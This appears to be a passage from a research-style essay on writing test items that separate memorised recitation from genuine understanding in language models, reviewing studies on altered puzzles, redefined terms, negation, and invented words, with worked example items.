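| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models that took the reworded version did better on it, by 5 to 19 percentage points, so resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. There were other causes too, since o1 failed 41% of the reworded items even though their answers were supposed to be obvious. Some of these failures may come from ordinary mistakes or unclear questions.

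The written solutions give more direct evidence. Human annotators checked eight models' solutions for assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original puzzles. They found these in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 solutions and 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, with the other models in between. Between 14 and 40 of each model's solutions nearly copied the original puzzle's solution and gave a wrong answer. Another 2 to 13 per model contained carried-over assumptions or steps but still reached the right answer, so error rates somewhat understate how often the models were reciting.

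In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, human markers gave o3 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%.

One of the original problems puts an ant at each corner of a triangle and has each choose a direction at random. Only two of the eight possible combinations have all three ants going the same way round, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, as a model reciting the original solution would. But the variant's wording is strange, and one model stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had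 noticed the wording and decided what the writer must have meant.

In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the accepted answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a frozen river plausible too but don't accept it as correct. Items like these partly measure whether an answerer guesses the writer's intention, so the study's low scores are weaker evidence of recitation than the annotators' findings on the unpuzzles.

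### Reasoning before answering

The evidence is mixed on whether a thinking mode prevents recitation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. But these are different models, so their training may explain much of the gap.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 158 simple Chinese text problems and an altered version of each. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about three points on the originals and lost nearly two on the altered versions. Reasoning mostly helped these two models with the problems they already knew.

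A model may recognize the new condition and still drop it later. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a model judge to check whether the early part of a model's reasoning reflected the changed condition, then calculated accuracy for only the cases where it did. Wu and colleagues' check similarly separates understanding a rule from using it. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the early reasoning reflected the condition 81.8% of the time for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 75.6% for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In those cases, QwQ got 49.2% right and Qwen2.5 got 59.1%. The margins of error are about seven or eight points, so this difference could be chance, but a second set of mathematics problems showed a similar gap.

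*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, 2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on simple problems, but the reasoning models' scores still varied a lot between versions with the same structure and difficulty. A lower score on one altered problem may therefore be ordinary variation. This is another reason to look at which wrong answer a model gives.

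None of these comparisons shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 recite with reasoning on. The newest models in the Riddle Riddle date from early 2026 and ran with reasoning off. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% suggests that at least one developer had already reduced the problem considerably, even for quick answers.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes smaller changes to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. It turns questions into templates with variable names and numbers. The blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations* reports that there were 100 templates, with 50 new questions from each. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method, so the new questions can detect a model that has memorised an answer but not one that has memorised a method.

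Scores fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers, and fell much further when they added a clause meant to be irrelevant. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0% with such clauses. The researchers concluded that language models were matching patterns and not genuinely reasoning.

The evidence from changing the numbers is weaker than it first appeared. When other researchers retested 20 open models with a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others, only 8 showed a significant change. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significant result for 4 of the 8. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for anyone, so a question writer who wants to detect recitation should replace numbers with others of similar size.

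Another problem is that a clause meant to be irrelevant may affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the repeat used 945 new ones written by a language model. Scores again dropped sharply, but many of the new clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In one, officials later ruled that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total the question asks for.

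GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost at most two points, which was indistinguishable from no change. This is good evidence that unclear questions caused much of the original drop. It may overstate their effect, because a language model chose which clauses to keep and may have favoured those that language models easily ignore. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops on those questions were not significant either.

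### When a change looks like a typing error

A sensible reader who sees a famous problem with one odd word may assume the word is a typo and answer the usual version. Someone reciting the memorized solution will give the same answer, so a grader who sees the predicted error can't tell which of them made it.

In one of Yan and colleagues' problems, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must work out how many hours pass before they meet. In the original, the cars drive towards each other and meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so the expected answer is that they never meet. But the question still asks how many hours it will take, which implies that they do meet, so a reader could reasonably think that the direction is the mistake.

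Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. With this assurance, scores on the altered problems were on average 47 points below those on the originals, compared with 52 points without it. If the models believed the assurance, correcting supposed typing errors explains only a small part of the gap on average, though it explains more for some models. For example, the score of OpenAI's o1 on the altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0% with the assurance, and to 49.4% when it also saw the original problem and its solution.

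As a side effect, the assurance lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered originals from 81.9% to 44.4%. It also often made models too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to decide whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. The assurance is also awkward for the 32 altered problems that had no solution.

Models sometimes ignore a changed condition that can hardly be a typing error. In a puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, the solver works out how many pairs of rabbits there will be if one pair breeds and its young breed in turn. Jang and colleagues made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model dismissed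 that statement as a typing error, though no careful reader would suspect one, and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Item writers can make a changed condition look less like a typo by stating it twice in different words. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon who is not a boy's father refuses to operate on him because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A version that simonw (2025) posted on GitHub begins with "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", which contains two details that a typo would not produce together.

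The question should also fit the new condition. "Will the cars meet, and if so, when?" allows for the answer "never" without suggesting it. The examiner can ask answerers to quote the conditions before solving the problem. The instructions to the model in simonw's post include this step for classic puzzles. Someone who quotes "father" and then answers "mother" can't have missed the word. It also helps to let answerers report a suspected misprint separately, provided they still answer the question as written.

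These safeguards make the change easier to notice, so passing such an item is weaker evidence that the answerer would have spotted the change unprompted. They may also encourage a new kind of bluff, where a model treats every famous problem as altered and gives the literal answer. A tester can catch this by giving the original problem with the same safeguards and scoring the two as a pair.

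## Terms whose exact meaning decides the answer

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "All fish can fly. A trout is a fish. So a trout can fly." is therefore valid but not sound. A student who knows only the everyday sense of "valid", roughly "reasonable", will call it invalid.

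In the question "Is this argument valid?", "valid" is a load-bearing term because its exact meaning decides the correct answer. To check for such a term, a writer can use a substitution test, in which replacing it with a term close in meaning, here "sound", must change the correct answer. When the term is covered, the rest of the item should not show which of the two words was there. The special word in a Winograd schema also decides the answer, but it is usually an ordinary word like "big", while a load-bearing term is often one whose definition the examiner wants to test.

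Items often fail the covering part of the test. "This lift can carry at most eight people. Can it carry nine?" has a different answer if "at least" replaces "at most". But people know that lifts have upper limits, so an answerer who skips the phrase still says no. A question about a board game works better: "The rules call for at most four players. Do they allow five?" Games set both minimum and maximum numbers of players, so the answerer has to read the phrase.

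Technical terms with misleading everyday senses are especially useful because the question writer can predict the wrong answer. In physics, for example, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for ten minutes does no work on it, but someone using the everyday sense of "work" will say that the person does.

### Unbiased and consistent estimators

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average height, μ, of the adults in a town and measures *n* of them, chosen independently at random. Call the first height *X*₁ and the average of all *n* heights *X̄*. An estimator is a rule that turns the measurements into an estimate of μ. Two words that statisticians use for good estimators have exact and quite different meanings:

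- An estimator *T* is unbiased if its average over all possible samples is μ, whatever the sample size. In symbols, E[*T*] = μ.
- It is consistent if the probability of missing μ by more than any fixed amount, however small, falls to zero as the sample grows. In symbols, P(|*T* − μ| > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0.

The test-taker must say whether each of *X*₁ and *X̄* + 1/*n* is unbiased and whether it is consistent. Heights are assumed to vary, with a finite variance σ².

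The first person measured is a random adult, so the average of *X*₁ over all possible samples is μ, and *X*₁ is unbiased. But it is not consistent, because it doesn't use any later measurements. If 30% of adults are more than 10 cm from the average height, the estimate is off by more than 10 cm in 30% of samples, whether the researcher measures ten people or ten thousand.

The average of *X̄* over all possible samples is also μ, so the average of *X̄* + 1/*n* is μ + 1/*n*. That is above μ at every sample size, so this estimator is not unbiased. To see that it is consistent, note that *X̄* has variance σ²/*n*. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, then gives

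P(|*X̄* − μ| > ε/2) ≤ 4σ²/(*n*ε²)

The right-hand side approaches zero as *n* grows. Once 1/*n* is below ε/2, the whole estimate can be off by more than ε only if *X̄* is off by more than ε/2, so the probability that the whole estimate is off by more than ε also approaches zero.

| Estimator | Unbiased? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| First observation, *X*₁ | Yes | No |
| Sample mean plus 1/*n* | No | Yes |

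Each term's column and each estimator's row contains one yes and one no. An answerer who considers only the term gives the same answer for both estimators, and so gets two of the four answers right. An answerer who considers only the estimator also gets two right.

An answerer who considers both the term and the estimator still can't get all four answers right by scoring them separately and adding the scores. Suppose they say yes when the sum is positive. To get the two yeses right, the scores for "unbiased" and *X*₁ must have a positive sum, and so must the scores for "consistent" and *X̄* + 1/*n*, so the total of all four scores must be positive. The two correct noes pair the same scores the other way and require each sum to be zero or less, so the total must be zero or less. The total can't be both, so this answerer gets at most three right.

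Someone who takes "consistent" to mean "steady" will still get both cases right, because a single measurement jumps around and an average doesn't. Adding an estimator that always gives 170 cm, whatever the data, catches this mistake, because its output never varies but it is consistent only if μ is exactly 170 cm. This estimator and the plain sample mean, which has both properties, also help against an answerer who has noticed the diagonal pattern in the table and needs only one lucky guess to fill in the rest.

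Test takers may still answer from memory, since the first observation is a common textbook example. The question writer can replace it with the average of the first two observations, which is also unbiased but not consistent. Dividing the total of the heights by *n* + 1 instead of *n* gives another estimator that is consistent but biased.

### Stating a definition and applying it

Asking what "unbiased" means would be simpler, but the question would be much easier to bluff, because the definition is in statistics textbooks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models can state a definition but then fail to use it, a failure it calls potemkin understanding.

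Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand an idea in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. They call such a set of questions a keystone. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a language model can misunderstand the idea in ways that no person does, it may pass the keystone without understanding the idea, so an exam designed for people no longer shows that it understands.

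Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, write its own under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

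Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. They had doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1, so the models actually got about 28% of the classifications wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, calls this doubling confusing. It also objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. The objection is strong because the study doesn't report how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of mistakes that they think such people wouldn't make. But the post is wrong to halve the writing and editing rates too, because those had not been doubled and the models failed about 40%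 of those tasks.

Some failures may have little to do with the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. It may have struggled more to find a rhyming word that fit the poem than to understand "ABAB". The psychology answers also depended on judgement, since the researchers used the majority view of experts on whether 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases.

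Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had a stable but mistaken idea of each concept by asking them to write an example or a non-example, and later asking whether it fitted. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The paper doubles these rates. In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades were unexpected in 31% of cases. The paper doubles this to 0.62 as well and calls it a lower bound on potemkins, but each unexpected grade reveals at least one mistake, which supports a lower bound of only 31%.

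The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to newer ones. The study's more lasting lesson for item writers is that a correct definition is weak evidence that the answerer can apply it, at least when the answerer has read a great many definitions.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested how strongly models favor familiar meanings. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their usual meanings. The models first answered multiple-choice questions about the terms without seeing the definitions.

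| Kind of term | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

These errors show that a familiar word is more likely to mislead a model than an unknown one. They don't show a lack of understanding, because the models could not have known the new meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy across all these questions rose from 69.9% to 96.6% when it was given the definitions, but only to 70.8% when it first wrote its own explanation of each term without the source.

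Item writers can make the same comparison. If answerers do just as well without the definition of a redefined word, the answer probably doesn't depend on the word's exact meaning, or some cue gives that meaning away. Asking the same question again is less informative. On 41% of the questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash first got wrong, ten further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

One real distribution contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly when given it.

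### Meanings redefined in the question

When a question states a term's new meaning, a wrong answer can't be excused by not knowing that meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collects tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One test tells the model to redefine π as 462, then asks whether π's first digit is 4 or 3. In over half of the model families tested, the largest model did no better than chance on this task. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar tendency in programming. When a program swapped the names of two standard Python functions, large models still preferred code that used the old names.

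In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on questions that redefined 15 constants and 16 units of measurement. They counted how often a model gave the answer that would have been correct before the redefinition, which suggests that it fell back on the memorised value. Some redefinitions assigned a new number, such as −10 for π, and others assigned the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The questions ranged from giving the constant's first digit to solving problems that needed several steps.

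The table gives counts out of 15 for three of Meta's Llama models under the most extreme redefinitions. Answers were free text except in the last column.

| Model | Several steps, right before redefinition | First digit, returned to old value | Several steps, returned to old value | Several steps, constants swapped | Same, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
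| Llama 70B | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Larger models can return to the old answer more often partly because they know more old answers, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Assuming the models returned only on problems they could originally solve, Llama 8B returned to the old answer on 3 of 8 such problems after the swaps, and Llama 405B on 8 of 11. The two larger models were more likely to return to the old answer when it was offered as an option. With only 15 constants, though, a difference of one or two answers means little.

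The harder problems also have a flaw that the first-digit questions don't. One redefines π and asks for the Earth's surface area. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the Earth, so the usual figure of about 510 million square kilometres is a defensible answer. The same objection applies to another problem, which redefines √2 and asks for the diagonal of a square. A better item from the study redefines a minute as 100 seconds and asks how many seconds there are in two minutes. The question contains the redefined word, and an answer of 200 or 120 shows which meaning the answerer used.

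Refusals to accept a redefinition need to be counted separately from other wrong answers, because a model that refuses has detected the redefinition rather than missed it. When Llama 8B gave free-text answers without worked examples or prompted reasoning, such refusals made up an average of 56% of its wrong answers.

Some current models have nearly mastered simple redefinitions. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 items from the task that redefines π. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. With the redefinition removed, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their high scores came from using the redefinition rather than some other cue in the items.

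Redefining symbols in logic can produce harder items. In ordinary notation, *AB* means "*A* and *B*", *A* + *B* means "*A* or *B*", and *A*′ means "not *A*", so the expression *AB* + *A*′*B* simplifies to *B*. If *AB* is redefined as *A* + *B*, the expression becomes "*A* or *B*, or not *A* or *B*", which is always true. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to three models, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered *B*. This was one of only 30 prompts, so it is more useful as an example of the error than as evidence of how common it is.

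Another of their items describes a NAND gate, an electronic component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate does the opposite, giving 0 only in that case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard behaviour. Thota and colleagues treat this as an error if the marking rules require the stated definition, but a reader could reasonably take the description for a mistake. Wording such as "In this question only, let 'NAND' mean ..." would make the writer's intention clear.

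A redefinition can also give away the answer by putting the expected word in the prompt. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, but a model that favours recently mentioned words would shift the same way. To tell whether the model applied the definition, the examiner also needs sentences in which "letter" is the wrong completion even under the new definition.

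### Negation and quantifiers

Small words such as "not", "every" and "at least" can also decide the answer, and they are easy to skip. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) requires that a passage edited by negation support the opposite answer exactly when the original passage supports the original answer. The language models tested often failed to switch their answers after such edits. They generally did switch when a passage contradicted the original answer without an inserted negation, so the word "not" seems to have caused many of the failures.

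Newer models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it.

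"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, however, and some of the repeated answers may come from treating "not" as a mistake. It is also too easy to pass by luck, because any city except Madrid is correct. "Which of these is not the capital of Spain, Madrid or Seville?" is more natural and has only one right answer.

The main evidence on quantifiers comes from programming. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change one important word at a time, such as "max" to "min". Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the edited problems. Ismailov and Asanova ran the programs on the original problems' tests, so a program that passed had probably solved the original problem.

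After such edits, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, which overstates adaptation because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. Roughly 8% to 15% of the unedited problems also went unsolved. Some of the passing programs may have taken the edit into account, because an edited problem can have the same answers as the original on those tests. The reasoning models were no more sensitive to the edits than the others.

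The most useful result for item writers is that the name of the function a model has to write can reveal the original problem. If the function is called "findMax", changing "max" to "min" in the text leaves that clue in place, so the item fails the covering part of the substitution test. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the descriptive names with a neutral one, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. In a separate experiment, they deleted most of the words in the problems, and about 85% of the programs still passed if the descriptive name remained, so the models must have recognised many of the problems from what was left.

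Ismailov and Asanova also replaced ordinary words with technical ones. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. Changing "characters" to "phonemes", the basic sounds of a language, didn't change the models' programs. But a non-space phoneme in a text is hard to define, and counting the runs between spaces is still a sensible response. The edit fails the other part of the substitution test because it changes the word without clearly changing the answer.

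### Disputed meanings and unrelated mistakes

Statisticians agree on what "unbiased" means, but many terms have no settled definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, compared collections of online messages that people had labelled as toxic or not. One collection counted any disruptive behaviour in a game as toxic, while others looked for hate speech aimed at particular groups. A message that spoils a match without attacking any group could be toxic under the first definition but not the second.

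Stating the definition in the question settles which answer is correct, but the answerer then only needs to apply the definition, not know the term. Even with the definition, the answerer may still get the question wrong. Casanova and colleagues tried definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvements on nine models, mostly from 2024, and corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. Some of the remaining errors may reflect doubtful labels, because two people can apply the same definition to a borderline message differently.

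Answer keys written by language models need particular care. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each of their collections against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the questions about made-up vocabularies, 13 of those about contracts, and only 3 of those about Reddit communities' slang. A wrong answer to one of the slang questions is therefore weak evidence about the answerer.

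A student can also know what the term means and still answer wrongly because of a different mistake. In the estimator item, a student may think that adding 1/*n* leaves the average unchanged, and so call *X̄* + 1/*n* unbiased. The examiner can check by asking for the same calculation without the term: "Over all possible samples, what is the average value of *X̄* + 1/*n*?" A student who answers μ has made a mistake in the calculation, while one who answers μ + 1/*n* and still calls the estimator unbiased has misunderstood the term.

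## Words the answerer has not met or may not use

A held-out term is one that the item writer keeps out of the answerer's training, the question or the permitted answer. A student who correctly works out the average of *X̄* + 1/*n* in a question that never mentions "unbiased" understands the calculation, whatever they think the word means. Leaving out a term can also prevent bluffing, because many terms have a stock answer that a student can memorize. The table gives an example of each of the four ways to hold out a term.

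| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented word, defined in the item | To *dorb* a tyre is to let out some of its air. Ana's tyres are too soft. Should she dorb them? |
| Real word coined after the training cutoff | A model trained on text up to 2025 has to define a Korean word from 2026 that literally means "heat-wave pauper". |
| Technical term left out of the question | A firm has spent £3 million on a factory that is worthless until finished. Finishing it would cost another £1 million, and it would then sell for £800,000. Should the firm finish it? |
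| Term barred from the answer | Why should a driver leave a bigger gap on a wet road? Answer without "grip", "friction" or "traction". |

### Leaving the term out of the question

The factory question leaves out the term "sunk cost", which economists use for money that has been spent and can't be recovered. A student who sees that term may remember that the right advice is usually to stop. Without it, they have to notice that the £3 million is gone either way and compare the remaining cost with the sale price. Finishing would lose another £200,000, so the firm should stop.

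Some students will recognise the situation anyway and say "stop" out of habit. The examiner can catch them with a minimal pair, in which the second item raises the sale price to £1.2 million. The firm should now finish the factory, because it gets back £200,000 more than it still has to spend, even though the whole project loses £2.8 million. Students who can't bear to waste £3 million will still get the first item wrong.

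Omitting the term works less well against language models, which are trained on many descriptions of sunk costs and can often supply the term themselves. If a model's answer begins by naming the sunk cost fallacy, the omission hasn't prevented recall. An economist might begin the same way, so the answer isn't necessarily a bluff, but the tester then has to rely on the changed price to find out.

The writer also has to replace whatever the term contributed to the question. For example, "unbiased" includes the condition "over all possible samples", and a question that omits both the word and the condition may have no clear answer.

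### Barring the term from the answer

In a 1966 talk to science teachers, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised a children's textbook that showed a wind-up toy dog, asked what made it move, and gave the answer "energy". A child can learn that answer without learning anything about the toy. Feynman suggested asking the child to restate the lesson without the new word. A child who has learned only the word "energy" cannot do this, but one who has taken the toy apart can say that someone wound a spring, which turned the gears as it unwound.

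Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gave similar advice in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*. The name comes from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or several related words. One of the essay's examples is the argument about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If neither side may say "sound", one says the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says nobody hears anything, and they discover that they agree.

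The examiner should also bar close synonyms, as in the game, or answerers will replace "grip" with "traction". A good answer to the driving question might be that water gets between the tyre and the road, so the tyre slides more easily and the car takes longer to stop. But "Wet conditions call for extra caution" also avoids the banned words, so the marker still needs to decide in advance what an answer must contain.

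Feynman's test works better for a child who has read one page about energy than for a language model that has read thousands of explanations of it, many in simple words. The model may be repeating one of those explanations, and Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that even a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply the idea. The examiner can make memorised paraphrases less useful by keeping the ban on the word and asking about an unfamiliar case.

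The ban also makes the question harder for people who do understand, especially those writing in a second language, and so lowers *u*. Someone who accidentally uses the banned word "grip" in an otherwise good explanation may still understand tyres, so the examiner can ask them to rewrite the sentence instead of marking the answer wrong.

### Invented words in Winograd schemas

*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special words in Winograd schemas with invented ones and supplied their definitions. In one schema, councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "Feared" became "plested", and to plest was defined as to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. In the paired version, "advocated" became "sparned", defined as publicly recommending or supporting something. The model had to use the definition to work out who "they" were.

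The researchers started with the original schemas and WinoGrande. They dropped items whose twin was missing and items whose special word was a phrase, which left 496 items. They took the definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database. A program made the new words by joining three-letter sequences found in English, so that they looked plausible, and added suitable endings.

For each item, the researchers replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidate nouns in turn and compared the probabilities a model gave the rest of the text. The table shows the results for the largest version of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, after it had seen five worked examples.

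| Special word | Help given | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Original | Definition | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Invented | Synonym | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Invented | Definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Familiar word, new meaning | Synonym | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| Familiar word, new meaning | Definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| Invented | None | 52.0% | 51.9% |

The last row is a blind test in which PaLM was not given the definition. It did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so neither the spelling of the invented words nor the rest of the sentence revealed the answer. Memorising the published schemas didn't help either, because each sentence has two possible answers and the missing word determines which is correct.

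Adding a definition to the original word serves as a control, since PaLM presumably knew the word already. It lowered the scores by only one or two points, so most of the 17-point gap between the original words and the defined invented words came from having to use a new word rather than from the extra text. The drop was this small only when the definition followed the sentence. When the definition came first, PaLM's score on the original schemas fell to 85.5% even with the original words.

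Part of the gap comes from extra work that invented words would require of anyone. Ten volunteers scored 91.7% on the schemas with invented words and 83.3% on the WinoGrande items with invented words. In an earlier study, people scored 96.5% and 94.0% on the ordinary versions.

PaLM did about ten points better with a synonym than with a definition. A synonym allows a shortcut, since a model told that "plest" means "fear" can swap the words and solve the original sentence. A definition may allow the same shortcut if the model can work out which familiar word it describes. To check this, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 items with meanings that no single English word expresses, such as "to wear something for the first time" (*estrenar* in Spanish). PaLM got 76% right, about the same as on the other items, so it probably wasn't relying on the shortcut, although 20 items are too few to be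 sure.

Familiar words with new meanings were harder than invented words, as they were in the experiments on redefined terms. An invented word is therefore a better test of whether an answerer can use a definition, because it has no old meaning to interfere.

An answerer can also copy a definition without understanding it. If an item says that to dorb a tyre is to let out some of its air and then asks what dorbing does to a tyre, repeating the definition is enough. An option that shares words with the definition also gives away the answer. The question about Ana's soft tyres avoids this by asking for a consequence that the definition doesn't state. A second item, in which her tyres are too hard and she should dorb them, catches anyone who answers no to every question with a strange word in it.

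### Reasoning about invented categories

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used invented animals to test whether models extend a category's properties to a new member. For example, a model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same text with "penguin" in place of "robin". On average, 22 models got such comparisons right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

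The researchers then put both birds in the same item, which introduced the wug as a robin and then the dax as a penguin. The model had to assign a higher probability to "the wug can fly" than to "the dax can fly". Average accuracy fell to 47.2%, but it was 59.2% when the sentence about the penguin came first.

Some models seem to have favoured the animal mentioned last, which raises their scores when the robin comes last and lowers them when the penguin does. GPT-J, one of the larger models, scored 26 points below chance when the penguin came last. Scoring the two orders as a pair would give no credit to a model that always chooses the last animal.

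Misra and colleagues also tested the models on the facts that the invented animals were supposed to inherit. When a model failed the simple version, by choosing "A penguin can fly" over "A robin can fly", it still got the wug version right 41.3% of the time. The researchers treat these successes as spurious. They are no more frequent than lucky guesses, but they show why a tester should ask about the underlying fact separately and give credit only when both answers are right.

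Psychologists have used "wug" and "dax" for decades to study how children learn language, so they are not really new words. "Wug" appears on Wikipedia, and drawings usually show a wug as a bird. Misra and colleagues repeated the test with freshly generated words and found similar results, with models making the same choice 80% of the time. Even so, searching for an invented word before using it takes only a minute. The models they tested are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

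*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested newer models on rules with exceptions. For example, a model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. It should conclude that the Zibber is made of titanium, then withdraw that conclusion if it is told that the Zibber is an exception. If the question were whether penguins can fly, the model could answer correctly from memory. Sadhu and colleagues generated the names from letter patterns, removed any that were real English words, and used a formal procedure to decide whether each answer should be "yes", "no" or "unknown". The test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

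GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% and 96.6% on two easy sets about properties passed down through categories, but only 64.3% on easy questions about general rules and exceptions. It did especially badly when a new fact undermined a conclusion it had accepted, giving the expected answer 3.5% of the time on questions about general rules. GPT-5-mini did so 20.3% of the time, although in 95.4% of cases it correctly said that the new fact weakened the conclusion.

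Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to revise beliefs, but another of their results fits poorly with that explanation. When the correct answer changed during a conversation about general rules, GPT-5-mini kept its first answer only 2% of the time. It may often have switched to "unknown" when the answer key had "no". That could be reasonable, because removing the reason for a conclusion doesn't always prove the conclusion false. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test people, so it is unclear how often careful readers would agree with the key.

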